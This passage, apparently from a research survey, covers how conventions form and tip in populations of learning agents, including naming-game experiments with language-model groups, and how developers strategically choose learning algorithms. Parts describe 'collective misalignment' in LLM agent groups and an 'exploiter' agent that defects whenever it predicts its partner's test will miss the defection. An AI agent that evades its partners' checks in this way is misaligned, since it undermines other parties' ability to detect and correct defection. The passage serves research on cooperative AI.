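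A seller could also raise prices by teaching a rival's program. In the example with prices of 6 and 2, a seller that always charges 6 loses 1 per round until the rival learns that 6 is its best price too, and gains 2 per round after that. With prices of 6 and 5, the seller would need something like tit-for-tat and a rival that remembers its own last move. But exploiting a rival doesn't always hurt customers. In the two-firm market where people competed against a best-responding computer, a person could earn more by producing more, which led the computer to cut its output. Total output still rose from 72 to 81 units, and the price fell from 37 to 28.

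## How conventions form and tip in populations of learners

Two learners that reach mutual cooperation in a stag hunt usually stay there. In a larger group, occasional mistakes can move everyone to the other convention if enough happen at once. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, worked out in 1993 which convention persists in the long run. It is often the risk-dominant one, even if another would give everyone a higher payoff, according to the summary in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026).

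### Counting mistakes

One of the games that Mohammadi and colleagues use shows why. The table lists an agent's own payoffs.

| | Partner plays High | Partner plays Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 4 | 0 |
| **Safe** | 2 | 3 |

Everyone earns 4 if all play High and 3 if all play Safe. But High is the better choice only if more than 60 per cent of the population plays it, so Safe is risk-dominant.

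Suppose ten agents play this game with random partners. At each step, one agent reconsiders its action. It usually chooses the best response to the current mix, but with a small probability ε it chooses the other action by mistake. If everyone plays High, it takes four mistakes to bring the share playing High down to 60 per cent. The agents are then indifferent between the two actions, and best responses can take the group the rest of the way to Safe. Going from Safe to High takes six mistakes.

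Because of the two extra mistakes, the group in this example spends ((1 − ε)/ε)² times as long with everyone on Safe as with everyone on High. If ε is 1 per cent, that ratio is about 9,800, and as ε approaches zero, the share of time spent on High goes to zero. Game theorists call an outcome *stochastically stable* if it keeps a positive share of the time in this limit, and here only Safe does.

The long run can be very long, however. With ε at 1 per cent, a group that starts on High needs about 1.3 million revisions on average before four agents are playing Safe at once. A group that starts on Safe needs about 8.4 billion before six are playing High. In a group of 100, leaving High would take 40 mistakes and leaving Safe 60, so the group would keep its first convention for longer than any real system lasts. Stochastic stability is a better guide to groups that are small or prone to mistakes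 than to large groups that rarely make them, where the starting point matters more.

### Attitudes to risk

Mohammadi and colleagues show that the selection can reverse if agents care about more than their average payoff. Their agents value an uncertain payoff *u* at

log(average of e^(β*u*)) / β

A positive β means that the agent likes risk, a negative β means that it dislikes risk, and at zero it cares only about the average. (Gonzales and colleagues used the risk-averse version.) In the game above, High becomes the better choice once its share of the population exceeds

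(e^(3β) − 1) / (e^(4β) − e^(2β) + e^(3β) − 1)

The table applies this to a group of ten.

| β | Share at which High becomes better | Mistakes needed to leave High | Mistakes needed to leave Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.89 | 2 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 8 | 3 |

In a large population, the long-run outcome changes from Safe to High when β passes about 0.28. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a switching point exists in every symmetric two-by-two coordination game where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case. The switching point also exists if agents make mistakes less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoff more, though its value may differ. If the same equilibrium is better in both respects, the population selects it regardless of the agents' attitude to risk.

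Seeking risk can lower an agent's payoff along the way. When 30 per cent of the population plays High, an agent with a β of 1 also plays High and averages 1.2, though it would have earned 2.7 by playing Safe. The proof assumes every agent has the same attitude to risk, so it doesn't establish what a developer could achieve by releasing one risk-seeking agent into a cautious population.

### Committed minorities

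A group that wants a different convention can form a *committed minority*, whose members always choose the same action and never adapt, rather than wait for mistakes. Their repetition changes what the whole population learns, just as repetition can teach a single partner. In the ten-agent example, four agents committed to Safe can overturn the High convention, but it takes six committed to High to overturn the Safe convention.

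Most research on committed minorities uses the *naming game*, in which every convention earns the same reward. Two agents meet at random and each picks a name from a list. They are rewarded if the names match and penalized if they don't. In the classical model, each agent keeps a list of the names it has heard, and after a match both agents discard every other name. Although each pair tries only to agree with each other, the whole population ends up using the same name.

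With two equally good names, a learner that knew the whole population's behaviour would switch only if more than half used the new one. A smaller group can still get everyone to switch because each learner sees only a sample. Suppose each learner uses whichever name most of its last five partners used, and 20 per cent of a large population is committed to a new name. By chance, about 6 per cent of the other learners will have met mostly new-name users and will switch, raising the new name's share to about 25 per cent. Now 10 per cent see a majority for it, and the process continues until everyone has switched. If only 10 per cent are committed, the new name's share stops growing at about 11 per cent. The committed share needed for everyone to switch is about 17 per cent when learners remember five partners and 11 per cent when they remember three, and it approaches one half as memory grows.

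The usual benchmark for humans is an experiment by Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli (2018), in which committed minorities overturned a naming convention once they made up about 25 per cent of the group. Theoretical models put the critical share anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, depending on their assumptions. The critical share also depends on how long the minority can wait. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents that move around a network while everyone else stays put. In many settings, the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, and it won sooner when the committed agents moved more.

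### Language models in the naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play the naming game. An agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt contained its last five interactions and described a game with one partner, without mentioning a population. With ten letters to choose from, groups of all four models they tested agreed on a single letter, and so did larger groups of up to 200 agents.

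They then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents without any history chose each about half the time, but groups settled on one letter more often than the other. The table lists how many of 40 groups settled on each letter and how many committed agents it took to overturn that convention.

| Model | Groups settling on M | Groups settling on Q | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
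|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Only Claude was close to the human benchmark. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone using Q moved to M without any committed agents. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 groups were larger, had a shorter memory and completed only three runs per test.

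The preference for M came from how the models responded to experience. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a name that had just matched and switched after one that hadn't, whichever letter it was. After two mismatches, however, they favoured M. An agent that had tried M and then Q, each time meeting the other letter, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in its history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Over many interactions, this asymmetry was enough to decide the outcome. A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), finds that interaction can also amplify or override individual agents' initial preferences, and that the effect of group size varies between models.

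### Memorised or learned?

The models may have known the game's expected outcome in advance. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the rules and asked whether they recognised the setup. Most identified a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match was to repeat it, and many also predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the groups could simply have been reproducing published results from their training data. They also object that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names to the one that last matched, which makes agreement more likely from the start.

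Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that all the models they asked answered as if they were facing a single partner. If every agent had followed the strategy in those answers and stuck to the first name that matched, different pairs would have locked in different names and the group would have stayed divided. Knowing the game also doesn't explain why M should beat Q, why a committed minority could overturn a settled name, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without such a minority.

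The reply is convincing about bias and tipping, but less so about agreement. A model could have learned from its training data to repeat successes and copy its partner after failures, and groups that follow this rule can reach agreement without any agent foreseeing it. Where the rule came from hardly matters for predicting what groups of AI agents will do, but it matters a great deal if researchers want to use these groups as stand-ins for people.

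In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a more direct test with 12 fairly small open models. Ten of them formed conventions, six within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Bin Tareaf still had the full record for five of these six. In all five, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions, so they had nothing to negotiate. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the five models still agreed on a common name, but took 75 to 129 interactions. The agents evidently shared a preference for a particular name as well as for the top of the list. Even then, they were much faster than the classical model, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

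Bin Tareaf also measured what share of a group had to be committed to another name before the group abandoned its convention. This tipping threshold was 20 per cent for two models, 30 per cent for two and 40 per cent for three. Gemma 2 and Mistral kept their conventions at every share up to 40 per cent. None of the seven thresholds falls within the 21 to 25 per cent observed in people, but the comparison is coarse because all seven are multiples of ten.

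Small changes to the prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. Phi-3 groups formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same description as a table. Llama 3.1 8B groups never formed a convention until Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested persona, and then they always did.

### Position in a network

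In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents on networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. The agents chose between two words, such as "young" and "old". Querying a language model for every move would have been too expensive, so they simulated up to 100,000 agents using records from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* of how four models respond to each possible history of five interactions.

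On a network with a few highly connected hubs, committed agents who occupied the hubs needed to be only about 3 per cent of the population to overturn a convention. At random positions they needed 16 per cent, and at the least connected positions 35 per cent. (These are medians over all models and word pairs.)

These numbers correspond to similar shares of the learners' meetings. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 neighbours each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they take part in about 16 per cent of the learners' meetings. A random 16 per cent of agents take part in about the same share, as do 35 per cent of agents if each has about four neighbours. The outcome seems to depend on how much of the learners' experience the committed agents provide, not on how many of them there are.

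Passaro and colleagues also compared the convention each model's groups preferred with its alternative. The table gives the median share of committed agents, placed at random, needed to overturn each convention, first when any two agents can meet and then when each agent has four fixed neighbours.

| Model | Preferred, everyone can meet | Preferred, four neighbours | Alternative, everyone can meet | Alternative, four neighbours |
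|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

For most models, though not Llama, tests in which any two agents can meet overstate how stable a convention would be on a network. In two cases, the network changed which word won. GPT-4o groups of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but settled on "he" in 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four neighbours.

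### Better and worse conventions

Since every name earns the same reward, a group does as well as it can by agreeing on any one of them. Some groups failed to agree. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement when any agent could meet any other, although they always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that groups of 16 agents on centralised networks often kept several names in use, and that a longer memory made them settle into this divided state sooner. The agents' choices looked more like fictitious play than like reinforcement of whatever had earned rewards.

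A naming game can't test whether a population would give up a safe convention for a better one. That would take a game with unequal payoffs, such as a stag hunt between many agents, which Flint Ashery and colleagues leave to future work. One test would have 24 agents choose between High and Safe, starting from each convention in turn. If the agents best-respond to the whole group, 10 agents committed to Safe should be enough to overturn High, while overturning Safe should take 15 committed to High. The experimenters would also have to swap the two actions' labels between runs. Otherwise, a preference for one label, like Llama 3.1's for M, could make a group abandon or adopt the better convention for reasons unrelated to payoffs.

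Such a test could also show whether agents would choose to teach. In the naming game, experimenters assign some agents to be committed, and those agents gain nothing by winning because the new name has no higher payoff than the old one. An agent that insists on High earns 0 instead of 3 while the others play Safe, and 4 once everyone has followed. It therefore has a reason to teach, but also a reason to let others teach instead.

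The evidence so far gives little reason to assume language models would find the better convention unaided. Most of the naive learners that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained in pairs settled on the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies larger groups whose members adopt one of two opinions, and separates the pull of the majority from the agents' own preference. As group size increased from 20 to 500, the majority's pull stayed the same or grew, while the agents' own preference tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be more likely to get stuck with an opinion their members would reject individually.

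## Choosing a learning algorithm as a strategic decision

A developer who deploys an agent has to decide whether and how it will learn. Other developers' agents will respond to that agent, so the decision is itself a move in a game. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, call this the *learning game*. Two developers each pick a learning algorithm without seeing the other's choice. Their agents then play a repeated game, and each developer's payoff is the average reward their agent earns.

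### A contest not to adapt

Suppose the agents will play chicken with the original payoffs: 3 each if both swerve, 1 each if they crash, and, if only one swerves, 1.5 for that agent and 3.5 for the other. Each designer chooses between an adaptive agent and one that never swerves, like Littman and Stone's Bully. An adaptive agent learns to swerve when its partner never does. Two adaptive agents settle on one of the two equilibria in which only one swerves, and they average 2.5 each if both are equally likely to be the one that swerves.

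| | Adapts | Never yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Adapts** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Never yields** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The designers are now playing chicken too. Each wants its agent to be the only stubborn one, meaning the only one that doesn't learn, but if both agents are stubborn, they crash in every round. If the designers can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses a stubborn agent with probability two thirds. Both then choose one 44 per cent of the time, and each designer's average payoff is 1.83, less than if both chose agents that learn.

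Designers choose stubborn agents less often when a crash is more damaging. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a version of chicken in which each player loses 10 in a crash, a player who swerves alone loses 1 to the other, and both get 0 if they both swerve. If two adapting agents average 0, each designer chooses the stubborn agent 10 per cent of the time. Both choose it 1 per cent of the time, and the resulting crashes account for the whole average loss of 0.1.

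If one designer can choose first and prove it, the other designer's best reply is an agent that adapts, so both want to be first. Clifton calls this a commitment race and compares it to drivers who visibly throw out their steering wheels. A designer facing an agent that learns during play doesn't need to prove anything, because that agent will learn by crashing that its opponent won't yield. Not every game creates this race. In the stag hunt, for example, two agents that always cooperate earn 3 each.

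### When the payoffs count

The table for chicken shows only the agents' final outcomes, but a designer may also care about what they earn before reaching them. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms each choose how fast their pricing algorithm learns. The algorithms reach the competitive equilibrium whatever speeds the firms choose, so the firms compete over the profits they make before then, perhaps starting from a period of high prices.

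*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that designers choose very different algorithms when they count only the payoffs after learning ends, giving future payoffs a high weight (a discount factor of 0.99). The paper argues that ignoring earlier payoffs makes sense only if the algorithms train together and the designers don't care what they earn during training, which suggests that the designers are already colluding. But some collusion can persist even when each firm chooses for its own benefit. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) lets firms choose among pretrained pricing policies and learning rates, and finds an equilibrium that scores about 40 per cent on its collusion index.

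Designers can also revise their choice of algorithm. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) models deployers who pick a language model for each round and use the results to update how they pick. Such a deployer is also a learner, so a rival could try to teach it to choose a more compliant model.

### Algorithms that nobody gains by replacing

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, ask for a pair of algorithms that are best responses to each other. In a *learning equilibrium*, neither designer can gain by deploying a different algorithm, whichever game in a given class the agents turn out to be playing. This is a stronger requirement than convergence of the agents' behaviour to an equilibrium. Schipper showed that even a rule that always finds equilibrium may be a poor choice for a designer whose opponent is already using it.

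Brafman and Tennenholtz also require the algorithms to work reasonably fast, and they construct a pair that does. If each agent has *k* choices, the agents spend the first *k*² rounds trying every combination of actions, which takes four rounds in chicken. They then calculate a Nash equilibrium and play it in every later round, using a shared rule to choose one if there are several. If one agent deviates from this plan, the other switches to minimising the deviator's payoff.

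The punisher may not know the payoffs, since the other agent can deviate during the first few rounds. It therefore assumes that every untried combination of actions gives the other agent nothing, plays the best punishment under that assumption, and corrects the assumption whenever a new combination comes up, which can happen at most *k*² times.

In chicken, suppose that under the shared rule the row agent swerves and the column agent drives straight. The row agent earns 1.5. Its designer would get only 1 by deploying a Bully, because the column agent would keep driving straight. This ends the designers' contest to have the agent that doesn't adapt, but they now have a reason to compete over the shared rule, because it determines whose agent gets 3.5.

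A second version of the algorithm maximises the agents' total payoff, which in chicken means that both swerve. In other games, one agent may have to compensate the other. Suppose a lone defector gets 9, a lone cooperator loses 1, and each agent gets 3 if both cooperate. The total is then highest when only one agent cooperates, and the defector must compensate the cooperator enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

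Both versions depend on each agent seeing the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show why with two games that look the same to the row player:

| Outcome | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff, game 1 | Column player's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Left | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Top-Right | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Bottom-Left | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| Bottom-Right | 1 | 500 | 10 |

The only equilibrium is Bottom-Right in game 1 and Top-Left in game 2. If the row player can't see the column player's payoffs, it has to infer the game from the column player's behavior. In game 2, the column player can act as if they were playing game 1, which raises its payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers the row player's from 6 to 1. No learning equilibrium that meets the requirements can cover both games. The problem disappears if the agents always receive identical payoffs, because they can play at random for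 a while and then repeat the actions that gave the highest payoff, without observing each other.

*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) extends the idea to algorithms that recover after agents temporarily fail to follow them, and applies it to auctions.

### Learning tit-for-tat

Trying every combination of actions is impractical in larger games, where agents improve their policies gradually. Clifton and Riché's *learning tit-for-tat* is for such agents. The agents' designers first agree on a measure of welfare, such as the sum of both agents' payoffs. Each agent then trains one policy to maximise that measure and another to minimise its partner's payoff. It uses the first policy unless it concludes that its partner isn't learning to cooperate, in which case it punishes its partner by using the second for one episode of 20 rounds. It also announces the punishment, so that a cooperative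 partner won't mistake it for defection.

Deciding when to punish is difficult because the agent sees only its partner's actions, and even a cooperative learner explores and makes mistakes. The agent therefore fits two models to its partner's recent moves. The first describes a partner that is learning to maximise the agreed measure, with an unknown amount of random exploration. The second can fit any behaviour. If the second model fits convincingly better, the agent punishes.

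Two of these agents learned to cooperate in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. They also cooperated with an "exploiter" that knew the test and defected whenever it predicted that the test would miss the defection. The agents punished a naive selfish learner effectively, but doing so left them with low payoffs.

Designers must also choose how much evidence the test requires. The table lists average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection pays each −2. The exploiter in these games expects a lenient test.

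| Agent's test | With a partner that uses the same test | With the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

A strict test punishes the exploiter, but it also seems to cause false alarms between cooperative agents. In the equilibrium of the larger game that Clifton and Riché tested, one designer mostly uses the lenient test, and the other deploys an exploiter 12 per cent of the time. The first averages −1.23 and the second −1.08. All the pairs were cooperating by the end, so the early losses would matter less in a longer game.

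The method assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards. Clifton doubted that the algorithm had much practical use, but thought it illustrated the strategic problems well, in a later overview of work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused on preventing large-scale suffering from advanced AI.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Designers who want to cooperate may still prefer different measures of welfare. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each choose Bach or Stravinsky. They earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives the lower earner more. Tossing a shared coin to choose between the two gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of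 their payoffs, another common measure.

If one designer builds an agent to maximise the total payoff and the other builds one to protect the worse-off player, the agents choose differently and earn nothing. A punishment rule doesn't help, because each agent classifies the other as uncooperative.

Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow more than one measure depending on how the other agent behaves. In their experiments, this significantly increased cooperation. But a designer can take advantage of the other's flexibility. Suppose two flexible agents toss a coin, and a flexible agent gives way to one that insists:

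| | Flexible | Insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is chicken again, with unequal payoffs. Stastny and colleagues also conclude that designers must trade off protection from exploitation against reliable cooperation.

This problem is hard to see in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has one obvious cooperative outcome. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview, independently trained LOLA agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but when they play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly, both often earn less than they could have.

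### Committing to a whole algorithm

A designer who can publicly commit to an algorithm does not need an agreement. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies a leader who announces an algorithm for a game of known length and a follower who then picks the best algorithm to use against it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a leader who commits to a fixed mixture of actions earns only 1. A leader who commits to an algorithm can earn far more by using it to threaten and reward the follower.

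The most a leader could earn is its highest average payoff over any mix of outcomes that leaves the follower at least its security level, which is 1 here. In the best mix, the leader defects against a cooperating follower two thirds of the time, and both cooperate the rest of the time. The leader then averages 13/3, or about 4.33, the same limit that an extortioner approaches by raising its extortion factor.

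The order of these rounds matters. If the good rounds came first, the follower would enjoy them and then stop cooperating. The leader therefore puts the follower's worst rounds first, and threatens to defect for the rest of the game if the follower ever departs from the schedule. Here is a schedule for 301 rounds:

| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
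| 200 | Defects | Cooperates | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| **All 301** | | | **1,300** | **305** |

A follower that refused at the start would earn 301, slightly less than it earns by accepting. The usual temptation to break an agreement by defecting in the last round doesn't arise, because the schedule already has the follower defect then.

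The leader averages 4.32 and the follower 1.01. But the leader has to know the follower's payoffs, whereas a designer who doesn't know them can still choose a Pareto-optimal algorithm. The follower also has to believe the announcement and plan up to 300 rounds ahead. A fictitious-play learner would instead defect from the start. If both designers committed to the leader's side of this schedule, both agents would defect in the first round, treat that as a breach, and earn 1 every round. With three players, even approximating how much a leader could earn is computationally hard.

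### Lying to one's own agent

People who use a learning agent often can't change its algorithm, but they can tell it what they want. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can gain by misreporting their preferences to their own no-regret agents.

For example, in the game of Up, Down, Left and Right, truthful agents settle on Down-Left, which gives the row user 2. Suppose the row user tells its agent that Up-Left is worth 5 instead of 1. Under these false payoffs, Up is better against Left and Down is better against Right. The agents' average play approaches the only equilibrium of the false game, in which the row agent plays Down two thirds of the time and the column agent plays Left a quarter of the time. The row user's true payoff then averages about 3.17. With larger lies, the column agent plays Left less often and the user's true payoff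 approaches 11/3, the Stackelberg value.

In this example, the user anticipates how the other agent will learn and gives their own agent a false payoff that leads it to teach the other. Both agents are ordinary learners, and neither plans ahead. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user with an action that is always best gains by lying whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the outcome of truthful reporting, provided that the user can misreport enough of their payoffs.

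If both users lie, they can both lose. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 0.5 to make.

| Costs the firms report | Output | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the truth) | 0.167 each | 0.028 each |
| 0.375 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 each | 0.020 each |

A firm that understates its costs makes its agent produce more, and the rival's agent responds by producing less. But when both firms do this, both earn less than if they had told the truth, though their customers pay less. In other games, both users can gain from lying, or the lies can cancel out. When no-regret agents bid in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, users have an incentive to misreport their values, even though the textbook advice for this auction is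 to bid truthfully. They have no such incentive in a first-price auction.

### Which learning rules spread

Developers might also copy whichever learning rules have done well for others. McAvoy and colleagues simulate this with their selfish and fair-minded learners. They calculate how well each rule does against itself and against the other, and let the more successful rule spread.

Which learning rule wins depends on how long the learners have before their success counts. In a simple prisoner's dilemma where a player can give up 1 point to give the other 2, selfish learning wins if the pairs have fewer than about 20 chances to update their strategies. Between about 20 and 60 updates, whichever rule is already common enough takes over. Beyond about 60, fair-minded learning displaces selfish learning even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at the start. Developers who judge agents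 by short trials would therefore tend to choose the wrong rule for long relationships.

The fair-minded rule needs both of its aims, a high total payoff and equal payoffs. A learner that aims only for a high total cooperates unconditionally, so selfish partners exploit it. One that aims only for equality often ends up with equal but low payoffs. Even when the rule has both aims, selfish learning can survive in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest total, however unequally they share it, because selection depends only on average payoffs.

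In chicken with the payoffs above, the fair-minded rule should displace selfish learning, since mutual swerving gives a higher payoff than taking turns. But McAvoy and colleagues didn't include an agent that never yields. Because the fair-minded learner tries to reduce inequality, it should sometimes crash with such an agent, which would lower the agent's payoff but also the learner's own.

### What rival developers would need

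The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AI systems may come into conflict even if they are intelligent and each does what its developer wants. It also argues that developers should consider agreeing on standards for how their systems bargain. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, emphasise that AI systems may be able to read each other's code.

In the simplest version, each designer submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both designers submit this program, neither gains by switching to another, but the programs defect if they differ even trivially. A more robust program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and every program in the chain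 then cooperates too.

These proposals require different things of the designers:

| Proposal | See the other's algorithm? | Agree on a goal? | Detect departures during play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning equilibrium | No, but its moves and payoffs | Yes, on a rule for choosing an equilibrium | Yes |
| Learning tit-for-tat | No, but its moves and payoffs | Yes, on a measure of welfare | Yes, from noisy evidence |
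| Public commitment | The follower must | No | Yes |
| Programs that read each other | Yes | Only if there are several good outcomes | No |
| Fair-minded learning | No, but its payoffs | No | No |

Reading a program is less informative if it will keep learning. A designer would have to predict what the program will do after training on future encounters, and be sure that the other side deploys the version it disclosed. Clifton also points out that transparency could either calm or intensify a commitment race. A developer that can watch its rival may notice a dangerous commitment in time to avoid making one of its own, but developers also have less reason to make a commitment that nobody can see.

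An agreed standard would address the disagreement over Bach and Stravinsky more directly, and developers could adopt one without disclosing their algorithms. They would still need a way to detect departures from it without missing exploiters or punishing honest mistakes. They would also need to know each other's true payoffs, but a developer could bias the standard in its favour by misreporting what its agent wants. Clifton and Riché suggest borrowing from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people do best by telling the truth.
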